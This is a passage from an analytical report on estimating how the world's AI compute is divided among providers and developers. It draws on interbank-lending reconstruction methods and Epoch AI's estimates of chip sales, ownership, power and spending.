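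The repair works only if the chances are right and none is zero. If the analyst thinks firms announce 10% of small contracts instead of 20%, the estimate rises to 800. If firms never announce small contracts, there is nothing to weight and the estimate stays at 400.

Ma and Chen estimate each cell's chance of being disclosed from the pattern of known and missing cells, which is always fully visible. They assume that a few shared patterns also explain who discloses what. For instance, one group of providers may be more open about one group of customers. In their experiments on ratings data, using these estimates to weight the known cells often improved the completed table. But the main term in their error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the numbers of rows and columns, so halving it takes 16 times as many of each. Their simulated tables had 200 rows and 300 columns. AI compute has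 far fewer large providers, and a table with a dozen rows gives little evidence about why firms don't disclose.

*Causal Matrix Completion* (2021) deals with harder cases, in which disclosure can depend on the values and some cells have no chance of appearing. Its method still requires the known cells to form a suitable pattern, and voluntary announcements may not produce one.

Compulsory reporting makes missing cells much easier to interpret. German banks have had to report any loan to another financial institution of at least €1.5 million or 10% of their liable capital. A missing cell in a table of these loans therefore means either no loan or one too small to report.

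### Reconstructing loans between banks

Bank supervisors sometimes hold complete tables of who lends to whom. Researchers can then hide the cells, estimate them from each bank's total lending and borrowing, and compare the estimates with the real values. These experiments test proportional fitting and alternatives to it, not matrix completion, because the methods use only the totals.

*Filling in the Blanks* (Anand, Craig and von Peter, 2014) compares two methods on the German table for the second quarter of 2003, which covers 1,779 banks and €855 billion of loans. The first is maximum entropy, which is the result of proportional fitting without prior information. The second is a minimum-density method, which uses as few links as it can. The minimum-density algorithm repeatedly picks a pair of banks, favouring pairs of one large and one small bank, and assigns them the largest loan that their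 remaining totals allow. It usually keeps the loan if this improves a score that penalises both extra links and unallocated money, and it stops when almost all the money is allocated.

They illustrate the two methods with an invented market of seven banks, which has 14 links and 20 units of loans. Comparing the reconstructed tables with the true one gives these results:

| | Real links found | False links | Units in the wrong cell |
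|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 14 | 12 | 5.8 |
| Minimum density | 7 | 2 | 7.0 |

Maximum entropy finds every real link, but only because it puts a loan in almost every cell. Minimum density adds few false links but misses half of the real ones. It also puts slightly more money in the wrong cells than maximum entropy does, because each false link carries a whole loan.

The differences are much larger in the German data:

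| | True table | Maximum entropy | Minimum density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links in use | 0.59% | 92.8% | 0.11% |
| Average number of links per bank | 10.5 | 1,649 | 1.9 |
| Share of a bank's borrowing from its largest lender | 84.7% | 12.2% | 97.3% |
| Share of a bank's lending to its largest borrower | 45.1% | 7.2% | 97.4% |

The last two rows correspond to a question regulators ask about compute, which is how much a customer depends on its main cloud. Maximum entropy implied that the average bank got an eighth of its loans from its main lender, when the true share was five-sixths. Minimum density came close to the true share for borrowing but gave more than double the true share for lending. The researchers could bring some features closer to the truth by making each loan smaller, but they needed the true number of links to know how much smaller.

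They also simulated the failure of each bank in turn, combined with a fall of two percentage points in every bank's capital ratio, and counted how many other banks failed. Maximum entropy generally underestimated contagion and minimum density overestimated it, so the true figure lay between the two estimates in all but the most extreme scenarios. Both methods were better at ranking banks. For the 100 banks whose failure would do the most damage, each method's ranking had a correlation of close to 80% with the true ranking.

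The direction of the error can vary. *Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market* (Mistrulli, 2011) compared maximum entropy estimates with the actual loans between all Italian banks. The estimates could overstate contagion, depending on the pattern of links, banks' capital and how much lenders recover from a failed bank.

### Twenty-five markets compared

A single country's banks might be unusual, but Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues (2017), in *The missing links*, tested seven methods on 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions, ranging from loans among six Canadian banks to payments among more than 5,700 US institutions. The data were confidential, so researchers in each jurisdiction ran the same code on their own tables and shared only summary statistics and scores.

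The best method depended on the measure of error. Among methods that produce a single table, minimum density had the highest accuracy (the share of cells correctly classified as link or no link) in 17 of the 25 markets. Maximum entropy and a variant of it did best on measures that compare loan sizes. One of these measures treats the estimated and true tables as lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 if the lists are proportional.

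Accuracy is a weak test when links are rare. Only 0.59% of the possible links existed in the German data of 2003, so an empty table would have been more than 99% accurate. The Jaccard score avoids this problem by dividing the number of links in both tables by the number in at least one. In the seven-bank example, minimum density scores higher on accuracy (79% to 71%) but lower on the Jaccard score (0.44 to 0.54). The published ranking lists only the best of seven methods on each measure, and that method could still be poor.

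The density of the market also affected the ranking. In three of the 25 markets (Canada, Korea, and a table of lending between countries), banks used about 80% or more of the possible links. Minimum density did not win on any measure in these three.

Some methods produce many possible tables instead of one. The best of these in *The missing links* draws a new set of links for each table, with links more likely between larger banks. The tables match the known totals on average, though any one of them may not. Having many tables helps in estimating compute, because the spread of values in each cell gives some idea of its uncertainty.

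### What carries over to AI compute

The researchers gave all these methods exact totals, calculated from the hidden table. Estimates of AI compute start from uncertain totals, so their cells should be less accurate than the banking results suggest. The tests also don't measure how well anyone can estimate the grand total, since every method was given it.

Estimates of aggregates and rankings were more accurate than estimates of individual cells, and this is probably true for compute as well. *Systemic risk in interbank networks* (Ferracci and Cimini, 2021) found a similar contrast in data from an electronic interbank market. Total risk estimated from balance sheets usually agreed with total risk measured from actual loans, except in turbulent periods, but the figures for individual banks often did not. The AI industry has been changing so fast that its ordinary quarters may resemble those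 turbulent periods.

The preference for sparse tables applies only partly to AI compute. Most German banks were small and dealt through a few large intermediaries. Small customers of AI clouds may do the same, since using several clouds takes extra work. The largest developers are different. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from both Google and SpaceX. For the part of the table covering the biggest providers and developers, the dense markets in Canada and Korea are probably a better guide, and the results there favour maximum entropy.

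Data on one kind of transaction may not help estimate another. Bargigli, di Iasio and colleagues (2013) split Italian interbank lending by maturity and by whether the borrower put up collateral. A link between two banks in one type of lending did not reliably predict a link between them in another. Purchases of model access, or of ordinary cloud storage, may therefore be a poor starting table for leases of AI chips.

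A regulator looking for hidden training runs should use the full bounds that the totals allow, rather than the range between the maximum entropy and minimum density estimates, which Anand, Craig and von Peter recommend for contagion. For the table with provider totals of 60, 30 and 10 and customer totals of 50, 30 and 20, the two estimates give a range of 30 to 50 for A's sales to X, but the totals allow anything from 10 to 50. The true figure could be as low as 10 if X had spread its work over all three clouds to make it harder to notice, and the banks in these tests had no comparable reason to spread their borrowing.

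## Chip sales: the world's stock of AI chips and its owners

The chip designers' accounts are the best basis for estimating the grand total that the fitting methods need. Epoch AI's sales database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. None of these companies regularly publishes how many chips it ships, so Epoch AI estimates the number from what each does publish.

### From revenue to a number of chips

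Epoch AI estimates how Nvidia's chip revenue splits between models, then divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips sold. It estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold about $23.3 billion of B300 chips at about $43,000 each, or 541,000 chips. One B300 counts as 2.53 H100e, so these chips come to 1.37 million H100e. If the average price were 10% lower, the same revenue would mean 601,000 chips.

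Outsiders don't know the prices or the split exactly, so Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range. It draws a random value from every range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the main estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles form the 90% interval. For the B300 in that quarter, the interval runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips. Nvidia's occasional disclosures of its total shipments of Hopper chips (the generation of the H100) and Blackwell chips (the generation of the B200 and B300) support the estimates.

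The evidence for the other designers is thinner. Google did not sell its TPU chips to outsiders before 2026, but it buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which reports its own revenue, so a similar calculation works. Google pays Broadcom roughly $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which counts as 0.93 H100e, while Nvidia's customers pay about $25,000 for an H100. Splitting the world's compute in proportion to spending would therefore greatly underestimate Google's share.

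AMD also reports revenue, but says less than Nvidia about what it sold. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and combines analysts' estimates with media reports. Its table lists the same 100,000 Ascend 910B chips for Huawei in every quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI warns in a note against taking the intervals too literally. Epoch AI has least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. The known Trainium data centres set a minimum, but the central estimates depend on indirect evidence. They have no intervals because Epoch AI hasn't modelled their uncertainty.

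Adding up the medians in the table of 28 January 2026 gives these totals:

| Designer | Million H100e | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 63% | Revenue, average prices, some disclosed shipments |
| Google | 3.1 | 17% | Broadcom's revenue and its price per TPU |
| Amazon | 1.9 | 10% | Trainium data centres, a few analysts' estimates |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% | Revenue and average prices |
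| Huawei | 0.7 | 4% | Analysts' estimates and media reports |
| Total | 18.1 | 100% | |

Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had put the total at more than 15 million H100e. The 18.1 million in the table leaves out most of the last quarter of 2025, because the Nvidia figures stop on 26 October and the Google figures on 2 November. Epoch AI's later estimate of roughly 20 million covers the whole year, so the three figures are compatible.

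Errors in the weakest estimates have a limited effect on the total. If the Amazon figure were wrong by a third, the total would change by about 3%. A 15% error in the Nvidia figure, the best supported, would change it by 9%.

### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of the H100e sold in each quarter since 2022. The slope corresponds to growth of 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. The interval reflects how far the quarters scatter around the line but does not include the uncertainty in the chip counts.

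The data also omit chips that Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold before 2024, so the addition of these companies that year looks like growth. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal because it estimates that the three made up under 10% of production in early 2024, but its own table puts them at about 25% of the H100e sold in that quarter. Fitting the line with and without the three companies suggests that their late addition raises the growth factor by roughly a tenth, which is well within the interval.

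According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The older figure of 3.3 is higher because it includes the surge of 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

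Google's purchases, by contrast, have increased. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100e. That capacity is almost two-thirds of the total the January table lists for Google over the three years before.

By the newest estimate, the total peak capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. The January table lists 12.6 million H100e sold up to mid-2025, which implies roughly 33 million by mid-2026 if later revisions have not changed the mid-2025 figure much.

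### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips by dividing each chip designer's estimated sales among owners. This is fairly simple for three designers, because Epoch AI assigns all TPUs up to 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia's sales are harder to divide because it has many large customers, which do not publish how many Nvidia chips, or AI chips in total, they own. For Nvidia, the analyst has an estimate of total sales and a few statements from the company about the combined holdings of several customers.

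Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50% of its data-centre revenue in the quarters ending in January and July 2025, and just under 50% in the quarter between them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. It leaves out Meta, which buys many chips but has no cloud business. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia instead said that "hyperscalers" made up slightly over 50%, and its finance chief explained that this meant the top five, which includes Meta. On a consistent definition, the big buyers' share fell by several points, even though the reported figures stayed close to 50%.

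Epoch AI based its starting values on estimates from two groups of analysts. In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI scaled Omdia's counts so that the five firms together made up 45% of revenue, a level it chose to fit Bloomberg's figures. Omdia's counts are therefore independent evidence only of the firms' relative shares, not of their combined share. Epoch AI then took rounded averages of the two sets and divided them by 0.88, because data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. This gave Microsoft 21% of data-centre revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

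These shares conflict with what Nvidia disclosed for 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37%, so Oracle's share would have to be 13% for the large cloud providers to reach 50%. Omdia's count implies only about 5% for Oracle in 2024.

To close the gap, Epoch AI adjusted the four shares by hand, using each company's capital spending (capex) to judge which shares could be higher. Proportional fitting would have multiplied all four by 50 ÷ 42, raising Microsoft to 25% and Oracle only to 6%.

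Capex is most informative for Microsoft and Meta, because both get most of their AI compute from Nvidia. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, its implied spending on Nvidia hardware would have fallen as a fraction of its capex in 2025, even though AI was driving that capex up. At 13–14%, the fraction rises slightly. The amounts are plausible, since Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year was around $200 billion and 13% of that is about $26 billion, a little over a third of Meta's $72 billion capex. But Epoch AI's rough direct model of how Meta and Microsoft divide their capex gave 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, which weakens the case for raising Meta's share.

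Oracle's capex was about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, half of Meta's, which alone would suggest a share of about 6%. But Oracle leases its buildings and says the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to 7–8%. Capex is a weaker guide to the shares of Google and Amazon, because Google also builds data centres for its TPUs and Amazon's capex includes warehouses.

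For Amazon and Google, Epoch AI moved one percentage point from Google to Amazon to reflect Bloomberg's latest estimate, and then added about two points to each to help meet Nvidia's disclosures. Taken one after the other, these steps lead to 11% for Amazon and 9% for Google, although Epoch AI's summary puts both at about 9%. With the figures from the summary, the fit looks like this:

| Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Analysts, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
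|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |
| Large cloud providers together | 42% | 46–47% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| All five | 53% | 59–60% |

The large cloud providers' combined share is still three or four points below the 50% that Nvidia disclosed. Epoch AI says that its estimates for individual quarters are consistent with all the disclosures, and "approximately 50%" could include a slightly lower figure. If Amazon's share were 11%, the shortfall would almost disappear. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Epoch AI lowered all five shares until they added up to 53%, which matches "slightly over 50%".

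The individual shares remain uncertain. Each percentage point represents about $2 billion of hardware, and three missing points could belong to any of the four cloud providers. Epoch AI considers a share of 5% or less unlikely for Amazon or Google in 2025, because the press reported large orders from both. It also considers 15% unlikely for either, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta. These limits rest on judgement, but they are much narrower than the totals alone would allow.

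### From shares of revenue to chips owned

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the biggest customers get discounts. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, reports that hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. Let *d* be the discount, *h* the hyperscalers' share of the market and *P* the full price. The average price is then *P*(1 − *hd*), while a hyperscaler pays *P*(1 − *d*). For each dollar, a hyperscaler gets

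(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average price implies. With *h* at 50%, this is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly. It also leaves out the chips that Nvidia designed for China under US export controls, which American firms have no reason to buy.

Epoch AI estimates the stocks of two other large owners, xAI and CoreWeave, from evidence about the companies themselves. It estimates that xAI had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, based on the capacity of its two data centres in Memphis. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of power capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI used this ratio, along with estimates for newer chips, to convert the power capacity that CoreWeave reported in 2025 into chips. The result was about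 852,000 H100e, including some chips still waiting for power. At typical rental prices, the estimated chips in use would have earned CoreWeave $4.9 billion in 2025, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion. There is no such check for the hyperscalers, because their AI revenue is mixed with revenue from everything else they sell.

AMD's row has the weakest basis. Omdia attributes half of 2024 sales of AMD's main AI chip to Meta and 30% to Microsoft. Epoch AI treats these shares as high-end estimates and extends them to 2025, with a range of 30–60% for Meta. These shares have little effect on the estimates because the January table has less than half a million H100e of AMD sales in 2025. Cutting Meta's share from 50% to 30% would remove fewer than 100,000 H100e from Meta's stock.

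Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that the five hyperscalers owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned the most, around 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the total. Its lead does not depend on each company's share of Nvidia's revenue, because its TPUs alone come to almost 4 million H100e (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), and 21% of Nvidia's total would give Microsoft less than 3 million. The order of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft depends more on those shares.

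Readers can easily misjudge such rankings from the intervals. Suppose that Nvidia has sold between 10 and 15 million H100e, and that company A owns 20% of them and company B owns 15%. Company A then owns 2 to 3 million and company B owns 1.5 to 2.25 million. These intervals overlap, but company A always owns more because both figures are shares of the same total. Epoch AI warns that many of its intervals are linked in this way.

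In 2026, analysts could no longer assume that Google owned every TPU. Anthropic, which used to rent TPUs, ordered $21 billion of its own from Broadcom. It expected one gigawatt of capacity during the year, or roughly 600,000 chips, and Epoch AI thought in April that this could be 10–20% of the year's production. Assigning all of Broadcom's shipments to Google would still give the right world total but would overstate Google's share.

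### What "Other" contains, and what the total omits

Epoch AI puts about a quarter of Nvidia's compute in a category called "Other", which is what remains after subtracting the shares of the five hyperscalers, xAI, CoreWeave and official sales to China. Errors in those shares therefore affect "Other" too. If the hyperscalers own 63% of Nvidia's compute instead of 60%, "Other" shrinks from 25% to 22%.

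Dozens of smaller AI cloud companies may own most of this remainder. Nvidia says that "sovereign AI", its term for projects that build a country's own capacity, made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Small cloud companies own many of these projects, so adding that figure to an estimate for small clouds would count some chips twice. Among other firms, Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100e for training.

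Some of "Other" is probably in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into the country in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers had bought officially since 2022. Smuggling changes who owns the chips but not the world total, since Nvidia booked the revenue from the first buyer. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips did not come from the hyperscalers, xAI or CoreWeave, so they must have come from "Other".

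Smuggled chips make a large difference to China's share. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's compute without them, or about 1 million of 20 million H100e. Including them raises the share to between about 6.5% and 13%. The newer version of the database lists smuggled chips as a separate category.

Customs records provide another estimate. Epoch AI's database of chip imports puts about 10% of the compute added since 2022 in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. This falls inside the range, but it is only loose support because it measures where chips are, not who owns them, and covers a longer period. Trade statistics can also reveal smuggling more directly, because two countries record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6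 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* treats the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although mismatched trade figures can have other causes.

The total omits Meta's own MTIA chips, which the sales database does not cover. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Half a million chips as fast as an H100 would add 2.5% to a stock of 20 million, so the omission affects the estimate of Meta's share more than the world total. The total also excludes Nvidia's unsold inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

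Epoch AI never subtracts retired chips, which creates an error in the opposite direction. This error is small because sales have grown. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up less than 9% of the January total, so even if owners had scrapped all of them, about 16.5 million H100e would remain. The deployment lag has a larger effect on how much compute is running.

### How the unit changes the answer

The stock's growth rate depends on whether it is measured in chips, computing capacity or dollars. Nvidia sold 1.5 times as many AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 as in the first quarter of 2024, but their combined capacity in H100e was 4.2 times as large. Spending grows more slowly than capacity because, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If new capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, spending on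 chips grows by a factor of about 1.7.

H100e measure peak arithmetic, which is a poor guide to some kinds of work. An AI agent works in many steps, and the chip has to keep a growing record of them in memory and reread it for each new token. The size and speed of the chip's memory can then limit how many agents it serves at once, whatever its peak rate. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and for communication between chips.

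Measured growth in AI capacity depends heavily on the unit. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to Epoch AI's sales data and finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. It assumes that each request comes with 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones.

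Blackwell chips explain most of the gap. Per chip, a GB300, which combines B300 chips with Nvidia's own CPUs, has eight times the capacity of an H200 in this workload, but only about 2.5 times its peak 8-bit arithmetic performance. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak compute but 73% of its capacity for agents. One H100e of Blackwell chips therefore has about 2.7 times the capacity for agents of one H100e of other chips.

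The owners' shares would change as well. Google's TPU v7 accounts for another 14% of agent capacity, which leaves 13% for all other chips, including every H100, Trainium and Huawei chip. Switching to this unit would raise the shares of firms that bought most of their chips recently. China's share would probably fall, because nearly all the chips that Chinese companies are known to have officially bought are in that 13%.

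The 4.6 estimate has a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, which reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind the designers shipped. The interval assumes a fixed workload, and a workload with short prompts would give a different figure. The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI compared it with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput. An error of that size has little effect on the growth rate if it affects all chips equally, but it would greatly affect estimates of how many agents the world can run.

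Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total stock cannot keep growing 4.6-fold a year if additions grow more slowly than that. The next generation of chips also offers a smaller gain. In Epoch AI's model, a Rubin chip has about 2.2 times the agent capacity of a GB300.

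## Power, spending and company filings: who uses the compute

Estimates of who uses AI chips rely mainly on how much electrical power a developer has and how much it spends on compute, because ownership data doesn't show who uses the chips. In a database of owners, the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent appear under cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Meta own large fleets but divide them among many activities, so an outsider who knows that Google bought a chip can't tell whether it trains Gemini, ranks advertisements or serves a cloud customer.

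Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own statement of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip stock, one disclosure, judgement |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
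| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip stock, judgement |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Chip counts at two data centres |

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the divisions that build their parent companies' leading models. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX. Chinese developers are missing because Epoch AI's researchers began with the American companies they knew best, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

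SpaceXAI was the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed a lot about the chips in its two Memphis data centres, Colossus 1 and 2. Epoch AI counts 554,000 H100e at these sites and adds about 61,000 for rented chips and other sites, for a total of about 615,000. The main uncertainty is whether some of the next 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were already running. Epoch AI's documentation puts the chance of this at one in three and lists a slightly higher median of 635,000 H100e.

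The order of the top two, OpenAI and DeepMind, is uncertain because their intervals overlap and the two estimates rest on mostly separate evidence, unlike the estimates of each owner's Nvidia chips. If their errors are independent, the intervals imply roughly a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to H100e in four steps:

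1. **Decide what the gigawatts measure.** Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on IT power. If OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings, the IT power was lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
2. **Allow for errors.** OpenAI rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, which could hide an error of 50 megawatts (MW). That is 3% of the 2025 figure but 25% of the 2023 figure. Epoch AI also allows for true capacity between 10% lower and 20% higher than OpenAI's number. The median after both steps is 1,950 MW.
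3. **Divide the power among chip models.** OpenAI mostly rents on contracts that last several years, so old chips stay in its fleet. Epoch AI assumes that the power added each year went to the mix of chips Nvidia had recently sold. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, the 1,500-watt chip gets 60 of every 100 MW.
4. **Convert each model's power to H100e,** at about 690 H100e per megawatt for H100s and 1,210 for GB200s.

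For the whole fleet, this comes to about 890 H100e per megawatt, and 1,950 × 890 is about 1.74 million.

Step 3 matters because newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024 is 384,000 H100e, or 640 for each megawatt that OpenAI reported. Applying that ratio to 1.9 GW would give only 1.2 million H100e. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, but its compute grew by a factor of about 4.5.

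### Checking OpenAI's figure against its bills

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The number of chips this could rent is

H100e = yearly spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours).

The spending in this formula has to be the rate at the end of the year, because OpenAI was renting many more chips in December than in January. If its spending grew at a steady exponential rate, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would rent 1.64 million H100e, the median of Epoch AI's spending model. Using the $16.3 billion instead would give 1.09 million, roughly the average for the year.

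The two results for the end of 2025, 1.74 and 1.64 million, differ by 6%. This agreement is good evidence because the estimates depend on different assumptions, the power estimate on the watts each chip needs and the spending estimate on rental prices. But the methods are not fully independent, since Epoch AI interpreted OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because that agreed better with the spending estimate. The spending model also has a wide interval, from 1.14 to 2.41 million, so such close agreement is partly luck.

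The results are further apart for the end of 2024:

| End of year | Power model, H100e | Spending model, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.64 million |

The 2024 intervals overlap, so the two models are compatible, but the power model implies growth by a factor of 4.5 in 2025 and the spending model implies 3.2. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI stated its capacity at a particular date, whereas the spending model needs an assumption about how spending grew within each year.

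### Anthropic's power and spending

Anthropic has not published its power capacity, and the best available figure comes from its main rival, OpenAI. In April 2026, OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 GW for OpenAI. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (Kim) gives the memo's subject line as "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Quartz, 2026). Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW for Anthropic.

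Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably accounted for about half of this power. They provide around 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the Nvidia and Google chips that made up the rest. The average is about 865 H100e per megawatt, and multiplying it by Epoch AI's median of 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

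One Amazon campus in Indiana held chips equivalent to about 470,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e), and Anthropic was probably its only user. Another campus in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, was probably also for Anthropic. Since Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips, a total above one million H100e is plausible.

Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet. Press reports put its 2025 cloud bill at $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offered several possible explanations: Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips, used chips that need more power for the same work, or counted its costs differently.

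Anthropic's prospectus, which became available after Epoch AI made its estimates, supports the first explanation. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 45% of OpenAI's figure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that it spent only $2.33 billion of this in the first half of the year. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) gives $4.38 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $2.95 billion for the last quarter, or $11.8 billion at an annual rate. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, its annual rate in that quarter was about $22 billion, so Anthropic was spending about 54% as much.

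Late growth therefore closes part of the gap. Epoch AI's median estimates give Anthropic 68% as much compute as OpenAI, which is consistent with 54% as much spending if Anthropic paid about a fifth less per H100e-hour. A lower price is plausible because Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper than Nvidia's. If Anthropic paid the same price as OpenAI, it had about 940,000 H100e. That is below Epoch AI's median of 1.19 million but still within its interval, so the true figure could easily be lower than the median. The prospectus can't settle this because, as Tom's Hardware notes, it gives neither gigawatts nor the mix of chips.

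A bill from one supplier can badly understate a company's total compute spending. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* cites the writer Ed Zitron's report that Anthropic paid Amazon's cloud business $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. That is 61% of the $4.38 billion total that Anthropic later disclosed for the same months.

There is no power figure for Anthropic for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI relies on spending. It estimates that Anthropic was spending $3.6 billion a year on compute at $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e. Comparing this with the power-based estimate of 1.19 million for 2025 implies that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold that year, but this mixes two methods. Using the spending-based estimate of 940,000 for 2025 instead gives growth of about 4.5-fold.

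### Chips delivered but not yet running

OpenAI reports the power of data centres already in operation. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI starts from chips bought, so it has to estimate how many were running. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers the chips, often to a company that assembles servers. The servers must then reach a data centre and be installed. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Problems with a new product can delay the whole industry. In early 2025, overheating reportedly delayed many GB200 systems for months.

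Detailed evidence on these lags is scarce, and Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. The lag matters only if the stock of chips sold is changing. If the stock triples every year, 76% of the chips are running with a one-quarter lag, and 58% with a two-quarter lag.

When sales are growing fast, applying an average lag to every chip also underestimates how many are running. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of an industry in which a third of chips start work at once and two-thirds wait a year. Suppose customers have bought 9 million chips in total, up from 3 million a year ago. A third of the 9 million are running, plus two-thirds of the earlier 3 million, which makes 5 million. Applying the most common lag, one year, to every chip gives only 3 million, and applying the true average lag of eight months gives only 4.3 million. Both estimates are too low because the recently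 bought chips they wrongly leave out outnumber any older chips they wrongly count.

Using a single average lag tends to underestimate the running stock when sales are growing. The size of the error depends on how much lags vary, and there is little public evidence on that.

### Dividing Google's and Meta's chips

Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million (69%) of the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. Given the range of lags above, the number running could have been from about 2.7 to 4.3 million.

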